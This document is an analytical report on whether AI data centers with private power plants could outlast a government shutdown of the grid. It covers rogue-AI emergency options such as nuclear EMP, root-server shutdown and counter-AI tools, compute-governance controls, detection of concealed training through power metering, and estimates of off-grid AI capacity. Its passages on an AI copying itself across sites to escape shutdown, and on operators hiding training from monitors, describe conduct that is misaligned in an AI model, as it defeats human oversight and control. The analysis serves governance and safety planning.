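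Most of the other measures aim to be more selective than a power cut, which stops a hospital's chatbot along with the training of a dangerous new model. One idea is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the rest. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training requires. Regulators could also issue operating licenses that expire, so that a chip stops working unless someone renews its license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", technical and legal controls that would block training runs above a certain size. Barnett wants people to keep using existing, safe models during a pause, partly because a pause that takes them away would be much harder to sustain politically.

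Electricity use is also too coarse a measure for detecting small sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring clusters starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Those chips need around 21 kilowatts, including cooling, which would not stand out to any utility. Useful clusters also keep getting smaller. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60.

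### An AI that has already spread

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies already run models such as Claude and ChatGPT in several data centers at once, according to a Vox article on RAND's research. If a rogue AI had copied itself to many sites, cutting the power to one would leave the other copies running.

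Vermeer examines this situation. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He therefore excludes cutting power to data centers, which he regards as too local, and military strikes on power stations, which would be hard to carry out worldwide. He finds serious problems with all three remaining options.

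One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States might take 50 to 100 of them. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack. Vermeer thinks the pulses might do more to disrupt power lines than computers inside buildings. If so, private power would probably make this option even less effective, because a plant beside its data center doesn't need long transmission lines.

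Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers went offline, most lookups would fail after about a day. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and cutting its communications wouldn't remove existing copies of it. The remaining option is to release other AI tools, either to hunt the rogue system or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer considers these tools somewhat more promising but highly speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

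Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, so prevention matters most. This supports the view that a power switch can't deal with an AI that has already spread around the world, but it doesn't show that the switch is useless. He calls the measures he left out "likely critical elements" of a full strategy. He also suggests that where officials know which sites to target, they might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using nuclear weapons.

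### Why the switch may still matter

The power supply matters most before an AI spreads. A large training run can't continue without power, and a model that exists only inside a few guarded campuses has nowhere else to run. Even after copies escape, losing the large campuses might limit what those copies can do. A few GPUs can run one copy of a model, but thousands of copies working on research or cyberattacks would need far more. How much this limit helps depends on how dangerous a few copies would be, which nobody knows yet.

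Most of the finer controls also don't exist yet, while a circuit breaker is crude but works now. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the verification methods they describe still need years of research. Some need new chips, and others need strong security against tampering.

Control through networks and operators may be just as hard to use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a huge cyberattack. About a week after the attack, in the game's time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Participants noted that the government would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, but said the United States had neither the plan nor the means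 to carry it out. If officials have to ask a company for help anyway, it isn't clear that asking it to disable chips is easier than asking it to turn off a power plant.

Finally, measuring a data center's electricity use helps outsiders find out what it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility that runs both training and inference, with an operator who is trying to hide the training. The paper finds that a passive meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training, in which all the chips work in step, and that hiding it is expensive. Scher and Thiergart had been more pessimistic, expecting that a developer could disguise some of these patterns at little cost. The result doesn't cover training in which the chips work less closely together, but it makes losing an independent meter look more important. An on-site plant's cables would carry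 the same signal, but an outsider would need the right to put a meter on them.

### What each side expects

Much of the dispute is about four questions. People who welcome independent campuses and people who fear them largely agree on how long such campuses could run, but disagree about whether it is good that they could run that long.

| Question | Private power weakens control | Dependence moves | Independence protects people | Electricity is the wrong thing to control |
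| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much computing can run without the grid? | Enough to matter in an emergency | Perhaps a lot, but each campus relies on one plant and its fuel | A lot, and more would be better | It hardly matters, because a finished model needs few chips |
| How long can it last without outsiders? | Months, if fuel keeps arriving | Not long once the fuel stops | Long enough to outlast a blackout or an attack | Long enough for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
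| Who may lawfully stop it? | Fewer people than on the grid, and perhaps nobody quickly | Officials with power over fuel, land and permits | The government, at little cost to anyone else | Whoever has authority over the company, its chips and its networks |
| Would power be the lever used? | Yes, when other controls have failed | Yes, through the fuel supply | Yes, if officials can cut off one campus alone | Rarely, and only as a last resort |

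## What a campus needs to run with the grid disconnected

A campus with enough generators for all its computers can still black out within seconds of losing the grid. To keep running, its power plant must carry the full load, with spare machines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. It must be able to start from a full shutdown without outside electricity, and it must keep frequency and voltage steady as the load changes. During a short circuit, it must deliver enough current for the circuit breakers to detect the fault and open.

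An operator can relax the first requirement by switching off some of the chips. The other requirements apply at any load, and a plant connected to the public grid gets help from the network in meeting them.

The simplest requirement is a way to start the power plant. Engines and turbines need electricity for their pumps, controls and starters before they produce any. A grid-connected plant can take it from the grid, but an off-grid plant needs its own source, typically small diesel generators or a charged battery, to start without the grid (a "black start"). Without one, a campus that had shut down completely would stay down until someone brought in a generator.

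Keeping the frequency steady is harder. American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and their generators turn in step with that frequency. When customers suddenly draw more power, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When demand drops, they speed up and it rises. Grids can tolerate only small changes. During the Texas freeze of 2021, the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) write in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, another SemiAnalysis report, that nine minutes below that level would have tripped protective breakers and blacked out the state for days. ERCOT cut off homes and businesses to prevent this.

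Inertia, the tendency of a heavy spinning machine to keep its speed, slows these changes. When the load jumps, the extra energy comes first from the spinning rotors, which gives the controls time to add fuel. An islanded campus has only its own rotors to absorb each jump, rather than the hundreds that share it on a large grid.

Fault current is the current that flows into a short circuit, and breakers use its size to tell a fault from a heavy load. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines push five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply only about 1.2 to 2 times, because their electronics limit it, so a campus that runs on them alone may be unable to clear its own short circuits without extra equipment. The usual remedy is a synchronous condenser, a generator with no engine attached, which runs as a motor and adds fault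 current and a few seconds of inertia. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost at $10–20 million for a one-gigawatt data center on the Texas grid. A disconnected campus might need more of them, but the expense is small next to a $5 billion power plant.

### Why AI training is hard on generators

A cloud data center serves many customers who are busy at different moments, so the swings in their power use largely cancel out. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips perform the same step at the same time. Their power use rises while they multiply matrices and falls while they exchange results. It can drop almost to zero for a few milliseconds when they save a copy of the model, and a network problem can leave them all idle for several seconds. When a long run ends and no other job is waiting, most of the load disappears. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a Google chart that shows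 swings of about 15 MW at an AI data center and 1.5 MW at a cloud one.

Inference is easier to supply than training, because much of its variation follows the working day. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) say in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* that demand falls to about half of capacity in the early hours of the morning. They estimate that gas turbines can change their output by 10 to 15 percent of load per minute. For a 300 MW plant that is 30 to 45 MW a minute, while a training load can change by 100 MW in a second or less. The generators still deliver what the chips draw, but the kinetic energy of their rotors makes up the difference, so the rotors change speed and the frequency changes with them.

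xAI had this problem at Colossus 1. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load there jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and matching gas turbines to it proved harder than expected. The danger was to the shafts that join the turbines to their generators. Each sudden change in load twists a shaft slightly, and a shaft has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth. Load swings near one of those frequencies amplify the twisting and shorten the shaft's life. xAI responded with a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that can absorb or supply power almost as fast as the load changes. These are presumably the same batteries that protect the site against outages. The account of the swings is SemiAnalysis's and not xAI's, but it is plausible, since Meta had similar trouble training Llama with only about 24,000 chips.

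Swings in load can also cause a plant to violate its air permit. Modern turbines meet their emission limits only above roughly half of rated output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. If the load drops below that level, the burners switch to a mode that pollutes much more.

Software can help keep the power draw level. Engineers wrote a setting named "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup" that gives the chips pointless calculations during pauses so that their power use doesn't drop. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Operators can also set newer Nvidia systems to limit how fast their power use rises and falls and to keep it above a minimum. Better smoothing reduces the amount of special equipment an off-grid plant needs.

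### A simulation of islanded AI data centers

Ghosh and colleagues tested several kinds of power plant on a simulated 300 MW training campus. They scaled up the power profile of a single Nvidia GB200 machine training a small language model, so the campus load swings between about 200 and 300 MW. This assumes that power draw rises and falls at the same time for every chip on the campus, which the researchers acknowledge is conservative.

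Batteries and solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current. A battery's inverter can be controlled in two ways. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage already on the wires and feeds in current to match, so another machine has to set the voltage and frequency. A grid-forming inverter sets them itself. The two use essentially the same hardware with different controls.

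The grid-forming inverters in the study mostly use a rule called droop control, in which frequency falls in proportion as output rises above its target:

frequency = 60 Hz − k × (actual output − target output)

With the study's settings, a 1 MW inverter shifts its frequency by half a hertz when its output changes by the full 1 MW. Other machines adjust their output in response, so the machines can share the load without sending each other messages.

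Each turbine in the simulation has a rating of 40 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is at most 40 MW of usable power.

| Plant | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 8 turbines | Enough power on paper, but prolonged frequency swings, up to 61.5 Hz |
| 10 turbines | Smaller swings, but continuing concern about turbine wear |
| 9 turbines and 50 MVA of grid-following batteries and solar | Large swings persist |
| 4 turbines and 200 MVA of grid-forming batteries and solar | Batteries take the fast swings and turbines follow slowly; voltage and frequency stay within 5 percent of normal |

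For comparison, planners in Texas treat any frequency above 60.4 Hz as dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues therefore advise against running off-grid AI training on turbines without storage, unless software or the chips themselves smooth the load aggressively. Extra turbines help with frequency, but with ten of them the plant would run at little more than half its capacity at the low point of each load swing, close to the level at which emissions jump.

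The paper recommends combining turbines with grid-forming batteries. Its 5 percent band is a loose standard for frequency, since it would allow 61.5 Hz. But a plant with only grid-forming batteries and solar panels stayed between 59.9 and 60.25 Hz, so the batteries can keep frequency steady.

To run for long without the grid, the recommended plant would need batteries and solar panels to supply 40 to 140 MW all the time, because its four turbines produce at most 160 MW and the load never falls below about 200 MW. Large battery plants typically store two to four hours of output, according to Pandey and colleagues. Even if all 200 MVA were batteries, they would be empty after about 3 to 20 hours without sun. A campus that wanted to run for weeks would need enough turbines or engines for its whole load, as well as batteries to handle swings in load.

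The same limit applies to the paper's simulation of a grid failure. The campus suddenly loses 300 MW of grid power, its batteries supply the load, and two turbines join a second later. Voltage dips by about 3 percent and frequency reaches 60.3 Hz, so the computers should keep running. But by the paper's figures, a turbine takes about ten minutes to start from cold, so these two must already have been spinning. Waiting for cold turbines would take about 50 MWh from the batteries, which is not much for a battery plant of that size, but the two turbines could then carry only about a quarter of the load. The simulation also used a constant load, which leaves out the swings in power use during training.

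Data centers already leave the grid automatically, at least for short periods. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in quick succession, and data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected and switched to on-site power. Their equipment is designed to switch to a battery that lasts about five minutes at the first dip. If the dips continue, the site stays off the grid and starts its backup generators.

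### How many spare machines

Vendors describe spare capacity by counting from N, the number of machines needed to carry the full load. N+1 allows for one unexpected failure. N+1+1 allows for a failure while another machine is out for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues work through two designs for a data center that needs 200 MW in total, including cooling.

The first has 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW. Nineteen engines could carry the load at full output, but normally 23 run at about 80 percent while the other three are in maintenance or on standby. If a running engine fails, the remaining 22 can carry the load at about 83 percent, and nobody needs to start another. Running the engines below full output also reduces wear.

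The second site has nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, or 270 MW. Turbines waste fuel at partial load, so only seven run, at about 95 percent of capacity, to supply 200 MW. If one fails, the other six can produce only 180 MW, and the eighth has to start. A cold start takes five to ten minutes, during which the operator must draw 20 MW from batteries or switch off a tenth of the load. A little over 3 megawatt-hours of storage would cover the full ten minutes. The ninth turbine is there so that one can be down for maintenance. Turbines produce less in hot weather, so the same site in the American Southwest might need ten or eleven.

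A campus that runs on engines withstands a breakdown more easily, but it has many more machines to maintain. The heavy-duty turbines that utilities buy produce about 400 MW each, so one breakdown could cut off the campus's whole supply. Pandey and colleagues suggest that redundancy with these turbines might mean building two power plants.

A mix of turbines and engines can also work. The Williams plant for Meta in Ohio has 306 MW of capacity to supply 200 MW. Its small engines start fast and can produce a total of 46 MW, as much as its two largest turbines combined, so they can replace the lost output if one or two turbines trip.

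### The Shackelford County plant

The campus that Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, will be the largest test of the engine approach so far. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, ordered 2.3 GW of engines in 92 packs of 25 MW each, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *INNIO Secures its Largest Contract Ever to Energize AI Data Centers*. Most of the capacity beyond the campus's 1.4 GW of IT capacity is for cooling. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a Texas site must provide for 1.4 to 1.5 times its IT capacity at peak, or about 2.0 to 2.1 GW here. Another 10 to 17 percent for redundancy brings the total to 2.3 GW. The plant should have much more spare capacity on cool days.

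The 620 engines that Texas permitted in November total 2,582 MW, more than the original order, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. VoltaGrid's first permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. If VoltaGrid installs everything the new permit allows, its capacity would exceed peak demand by roughly 23 to 32 percent.

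Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a profile of the campus, describes a design from the permit filing with up to 250 gas engines of 3.22 MW and up to 370 of 4.80 MW, in ten power blocks. Twenty diesel engines of about 1.5 MW each provide black start, which means starting the plant without outside power. Losing any one gas engine would remove less than 0.2 percent of the plant's capacity, so only something that stops many engines at once, such as a loss of gas, is likely to stop the campus. Cleanview found no public plan to connect the campus to the grid.

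VoltaGrid handles load swings differently from xAI. It pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, and it promised Oracle "zero reliance on battery storage" when it announced their 2.3 GW deal (VoltaGrid, 2025). The equipment maker ABB has sold VoltaGrid 27 condensers for several American sites. These have flywheels, heavy wheels that can store or release energy for 5 to 30 seconds. VoltaGrid ordered 35 more condensers from ABB in 2026. The announcements don't specify which machines will go to Shackelford County.

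This doesn't contradict the simulation, which tested neither engines nor flywheels. By Ghosh and colleagues' figures, engines can change their output at least seven times as fast as turbines, and they supply plenty of fault current. But nobody has run this much synchronized computing on engines alone, and VoltaGrid's assurance remains a sales claim until the campus has operated at full load.

Fuel cells are further from being able to run a campus without the grid. They rely on supercapacitors, which release a burst of power while the cells increase their output. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Oracle's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors; the largest precedent is 58 MW.

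### Why many operators still want the grid

Over the past decade, the American grid was available 99.93 percent of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Off-grid projects planning for 99 percent availability would be without power for about 88 hours a year, and those planning for 99.9 percent for about nine hours. They expect a grid connection to cut that downtime tenfold.

That improvement is smaller than a simple calculation would give. If a plant is down 1 percent of the time, the grid is down 0.07 percent of the time, and either can carry the full load, both should be down at once for only about four minutes a year. The operators may be allowing for a grid connection too small for the full load, for failures in switching between the two, or for events that disable both. The 2021 freeze, for example, shut down several large gas plants just as demand for heating rose sharply.

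Microsoft says it chose the Atlanta site for its Fairwater data center because the utility power there is resilient enough for the company to omit on-site generation and backup batteries for the GPUs. It expects 99.99 percent availability, but the GPUs would stop as soon as the utility disconnected them.

Developers who build their own power plants often keep the option of connecting to the grid later. Vantage, the developer in Shackelford County, has a separate agreement with Liberty Energy for up to 1 GW of on-site power. According to BIC Magazine's *Vantage Data Centers and Liberty Energy announce strategic partnership*, those systems can run on their own or connect to the grid later for efficiency and reliability.

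Connecting to the grid can make a campus less able to run alone. Near Midland, Texas, an unnamed AI company has contracted for 486 MW of on-site power from late 2027, and a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow as early as 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). If the campus grows to use all 800 MW without adding generators, its own plant will no longer be able to power all of it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a similar path, in which the developer removes some of the turbines when the grid connection arrives, after four or five years, and uses the freed circuits to power more data center buildings. With fewer turbines and more buildings, the campus couldn't run alone for as long as it could before it was connected.

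## How much AI compute could run without the grid

Published totals for on-site power at data centers in 2026 range from about 2 GW, for plants running in the first half of the year, to 189 GW, for everything developers had proposed or begun to build. Only a running plant can keep an AI system going without the grid, so the low figures are a better guide to present capacity, while the high ones are more relevant to the end of the decade.

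### What the published counts measure

Cleanview's February count of on-site power covered 46 American data centers and 56 GW, and the total had roughly doubled by October. Its researchers read air permits and company filings, which often list the exact machines, and use satellite images to check construction. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) gives the firm's August total.

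BloombergNEF counts gas plants at data centers worldwide, using permits, news reports and company announcements. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives its March figures, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives its November figures. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants and supports clean energy, reports the largest total (Martos, 2026).

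Two other figures measure different things. SemiAnalysis adds up binding orders for generating equipment, while Enverus forecasts how much demand on-site plants will serve (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Total | Under construction | Operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanview | February | 46 US data centers | 56 GW | — | — |
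| Cleanview | June | 59 US data centers | about 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Cleanview, in AFP | August | about 60 US data centers | 97 GW | — | about 2 GW |
| Cleanview, in Newsroom America | October | over 100 US gas plants | over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg | March | 115 gas projects worldwide | about 114 GW | about 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | November | proposed gas plants worldwide | 181 GW (US: 165 GW) | — | — |
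| Global Energy Monitor, in Martos | August | US gas plants of 50 MW or more, mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | not in total |
| SemiAnalysis, in Holbrook and colleagues | September | binding orders for AI sites | 75 GW | — | about 3 GW of IT capacity by year-end |
| Enverus, in Haubert | August | forecast of US data center demand served on site, 2026–2030 | 22.5 GW | — | — |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. Global Energy Monitor includes plants that are "behind-the-meter or dedicated", so a utility's power station can count if it exists mainly to serve a data center, even though its electricity travels over the public grid. Cleanview's total should exclude such a plant. BloombergNEF covers all data centers, including those that do no AI work, and its total combines projects at different stages.

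The totals also mix units. Most are nameplate capacity, the most the generators are designed to produce. Enverus's 22.5 GW is the demand the plants would serve. Enverus expects that serving 25.5 GW of industrial demand, including the data centers, will take 31.6 GW of generators. SemiAnalysis's 3 GW is IT capacity, which also leaves out cooling. So SemiAnalysis's 3 GW and Cleanview's 4.9 GW could easily be measures of the same machines.

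Cleanview's figures are hard to reconcile. On October 21, Cleanview wrote that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applied to the June figures, those increases give about 4 GW of each. Newsroom America's figure of 4.9 GW operating is close to that, but its 15.8 GW under construction is more than three times as much. Cleanview may have changed what it counts as under construction. In June, it listed 1.1 GW of power plants under construction but about 7.8 GW of plants at data centers where building work had begun, some of them with no generators visible yet. If the newer figure uses the broader definition, some of the 15.8 GW has only been ordered or permitted.

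### How much of it may never exist

Of the 90 GW in Cleanview's total in June, 60 percent had only been announced, 36 percent had permits, 1.2 percent was under construction and 2.2 percent was operating. The announced projects are the most doubtful. Fermi America's Project Matador, planned near Amarillo, Texas, could reach 17 GW, and Joule's campus in Utah could reach 12 GW. Neither had a tenant, and together they made up nearly a third of Cleanview's total if it counted both at full size. Fermi's website described Matador as under construction, but satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. Cleanview says Fermi can't raise the money to build without a tenant.

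A permit is only somewhat better evidence. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas whose developer paid a $900 fee and got its authorization in less than four weeks. The developer didn't have to show that it had a customer, financing, equipment or gas. At another Texas campus, the pending air permit covers 5,230 MW of generators, while the gas contract would supply enough fuel for about 750 MW. The developer may sign more contracts, or it may have asked for a large permit to keep its options open.

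SemiAnalysis's 75 GW of orders is more impressive than a similar total of announcements because ordering machines costs money. It is more than twice the capacity that Cleanview listed in June as permitted, under construction or operating, so many buyers presumably ordered before they had permits. Some projects will fail after their machines are ordered. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for turbines, supplied partly by failed projects and partly by speculators who paid deposits without having a site.

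Global Energy Monitor's total should be discounted the most. More than half of its data center projects name no manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter list no start year. Martos herself says it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance of being built. Even projects that look settled often fail. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of power plant projects since 2020 after signing full connection agreements, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

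### Which large campuses could run alone

The table below sorts eight well-known campuses by how much they depend on the grid. An "islandable" campus has a grid connection but enough generating capacity to meet its power demand without the grid. The classification is based only on capacity and doesn't account for the starting equipment and frequency control that a disconnected plant also needs.

| Campus | Own generation | Classification | What is not public or not settled |
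| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | about 190 MW of turbines in late 2025 | Grid-supplied, islandable only in part | How many turbines remain |
| Colossus 2, Memphis and Southaven (xAI) | about 1.3 GW of turbines | Probably islandable | Its full load and the size of any grid connection |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 360 MW running, about 1.2 GW planned | Islandable only in part | Whether the finished plant could carry the site |
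| Shackelford County, Texas (OpenAI) | 2.58 GW of engines permitted | Off-grid | How it performs at full load |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle and OpenAI) | 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned | Apparently off-grid, not yet running | Start date, any later grid connection |
| Armstrong County, Texas (Google) | about 930 MW of turbines planned | Disputed | Whether the turbines and the grid supply the same buildings |
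| Anthropic's Texas campus | over 1.5 GW planned | Off-grid, according to its developer | How much equipment it has on order |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | no primary plant of its own | Grid-supplied | Terms of the utility's supply |

The figure for Colossus 2, about 1.3 GW, is Cleanview's total of 1,498 MW for the two xAI sites minus the 190 MW at Colossus 1. In March, Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines for Colossus 2, so the site should keep most of this capacity after the temporary machines are gone.

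Abilene's turbines fall well short of powering the whole campus for now. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers, the campus has as much computing power as 1,019,000 H100 chips. That many H100s would need over 1.3 GW, including cooling. Even if Abilene's newer chips do twice as much work per watt, the campus needs nearly double the 360 MW that its turbines can produce. Its developer, Crusoe, plans to use the turbines to power training until the grid connection reaches full size, then keep them as backup.

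SemiAnalysis has described the power supply for Google's campus in two ways. Holbrook and colleagues write that its turbines will be off-grid. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues listed agreements for 525.5 MW from an existing generator that also serves the public grid. Both could be true if the campus has two separate electrical systems. Either way, 930 MW of turbines could not power the campus alone if it has the 1 GW of IT capacity reported in June.

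Sources disagree in a similar way about Hyperion. According to the June article, Meta built the site around dedicated gas instead of an early grid connection. But Holbrook and colleagues identify the gas pipeline's customer as the utility Entergy, whose new power plants will supply Hyperion over the grid. Their account is more specific and probably right. Global Energy Monitor's definition seems to include plants like Entergy's, which helps explain the group's high total.

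A campus can also move from one class to another. Meta's data center in El Paso will run off-grid on 813 small gas generators for its first five years. Cleanview expects the local utility to seek approval to connect the plant after that. Meta's plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will also start off-grid, but it is a few hundred feet from a large substation.

### The share of AI computing that could run alone

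No one publishes this share, but it can be estimated. The best available total for AI computing comes from Epoch AI's database, which in July 2026 covered 99 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. Cleanview's June count is a better starting point for the estimate than the newer October count because it dates from about the same time as Epoch AI's total and lists every operating plant by name.

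Four on-site plants with a total capacity of 1,990 MW were running in June. The two at the Colossus sites together had 1,498 MW, Abilene's had 360 MW, and the one at Vantage's data center in Virginia had 132 MW.

The plants at Abilene and Colossus 1 (190 MW) are too small for their sites. Removing them leaves 1,440 MW, nearly all of it at Colossus 2.

Some of that capacity has to stay in reserve as spare machines. Haubert reports that data centers need generating capacity of 1.1 to 1.5 times their demand, depending on the technology. Dividing by these factors leaves 960 to 1,310 MW to meet demand.

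**Cooling and losses.** Where it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that the whole facility draws up to 1.4 times its IT capacity, or about 1.2 times at companies such as Google and Amazon. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 690 to 940 MW for the computers.

That is 4 to 6 percent of the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's database. This estimate depends almost entirely on Colossus 2. If its turbines can't carry the site's full load, the share drops to about half a percent.

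The same steps give a much less certain estimate for October, because the sources don't name all the plants behind the 4.9 GW.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site plants running | 2.0 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Of which able to carry their whole site | 1.4 GW | 2.9–4.4 GW |
| After allowing for spare machines | 1.0–1.3 GW | 1.9–4.0 GW |
| After cooling and losses | 0.7–0.9 GW | 1.4–2.8 GW |
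| AI data centers in Epoch AI's database | 15.7 GW | 15.7–19 GW |
| Share able to run alone | 4–6% | 7–18% |

The October column assumes that between half and all of the capacity added since June can power its site without the grid. It also relies on a guess about how much Epoch AI's total grew. The low estimate of the share assumes the total grew as fast as the record for the largest single data center, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The high estimate assumes the total didn't grow, which can't be right, so the true share is probably below 18 percent.

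Other assumptions could raise or lower the June share. Epoch AI's database doesn't cover all AI computing, and Epoch AI separately estimates that running every AI chip sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. The June share is 3 to 4 percent of that total. But a campus whose power plant is too small to run all its chips could still run some of them. Counting the part of Abilene and Colossus 1 that could run this way raises the June share to between 6 and 8 percent of the 15.7 GW.

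The share of computing that could run without the grid also varies widely between companies. Sites that could do so probably hold most of xAI's computing, but in mid-2026 they held little or none of Google's. If one company's system became dangerous, that company's figure would matter far more than the industry average.

### Outside the United States

BloombergNEF's November figures imply about 16 GW of proposed gas plants outside the United States. According to Refresher, Britain's finance minister, John Healey, has approved temporary fossil-fuel plants beside data centers that are waiting for a grid connection.

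Developers may have less reason to build on-site power plants in some emerging markets. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) examines Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia and finds that the grid in some such markets connects data centers fairly quickly, often with coal power.

The totals above have no separate figure for on-site power at Chinese data centers, which is a large gap in the evidence. If China had a lot of on-site power, the share of the world's AI compute that could run without the grid would be higher than estimated here.

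### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Enverus and SemiAnalysis both expect on-site power to grow quickly. Enverus expects on-site plants to serve about 36 percent of the data center capacity that the United States adds between 2026 and 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects the share to be well over half from 2028 on.

The forecasts differ even more on how much data center capacity will be added. Enverus's figures imply about 62 GW over the five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect annual additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, so 2030 alone would exceed Enverus's five-year total. If on-site plants supplied half of the 84 GW, they would serve 42 GW of new capacity that year, nearly twice what Enverus expects them to serve over all five years.

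SemiAnalysis bases its forecast on a shortage of grid power. It calculates that the United States is adding barely 15 GW a year of power that grid operators can count on, shared among all customers, and that spare capacity will run out by 2027. AI companies would then have to supply their own power or wait. The argument depends on them continuing to pay almost any price for power.

Enverus's forecast may soon prove too low. At its ratio of generators to demand, 22.5 GW of data center demand needs about 28 GW of generators. By October 2026, 4.9 GW was running and another 15.8 GW was under construction, which together make up about three quarters of the 28 GW. If developers finish these plants by 2028 and keep starting new ones, they will pass Enverus's figure well before 2030. The forecast could still hold if much of the 15.8 GW is at sites where the data center is partly built but work on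 the generators hasn't started.

For SemiAnalysis's forecast to hold, on-site plants would need to serve more than 21 GW of new demand in 2028. This assumes that data center additions grow steadily between the firm's figures for 2026 and 2030, which would put them at about 42 GW that year. Manufacturers would have to deliver far more machines than they do now. Bloom Energy, which makes nearly all the fuel cells on order, can build 1 GW a year and plans to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026. INNIO, which supplies the engines for Shackelford County, expects to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

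Faster grid connections would also undermine the forecast. PJM now has an accelerated process that studies new power plants in about ten months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that the grid could take tens of gigawatts more demand if data centers agreed to cut their power use for a limited number of hours a year, but they doubt this will happen soon. BloombergNEF finds that most policies for speeding up connections are too new to judge. One of the few with clear results is an Ohio tariff that makes large customers commit money in advance. It reduced the utility's list of requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

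The shorter-range forecasts have been too low so far. In June, Cleanview expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW of on-site capacity to be running by the end of 2026, but 4.9 GW was already running by October. Part of the difference may come from plants its earlier count missed, since Cleanview mentions that one of the largest in the country recently began operating with almost no media attention. For the end of 2027 it forecast 5 to 13 GW, and developers had nearly reached the bottom of that range more than a year early.

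## Dependence on gas pipelines and fuel contracts

In mid-2026, nearly all the AI computing that could run without the grid ran on natural gas. A data center can keep a day or two of diesel in ordinary tanks, but gas takes up so much space that power plants usually burn it as it arrives. A gas-powered campus therefore depends from hour to hour on a chain of equipment that mostly belongs to other companies.

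### From the well to the generator

| Step | What happens | Who usually runs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well | Gas comes out of the ground, often with oil and water | An oil and gas producer |
| Gathering | Small pipes collect the gas from many wells | The producer or a specialized "midstream" company |
| Processing | A plant removes water, impurities and heavier fuels such as propane | A midstream company |
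| Transmission | A large pipeline carries the gas, and compressors along the way restore its pressure | A pipeline company |
| Lateral | A branch line runs from the large pipeline to the site | A pipeline company, sometimes the developer |
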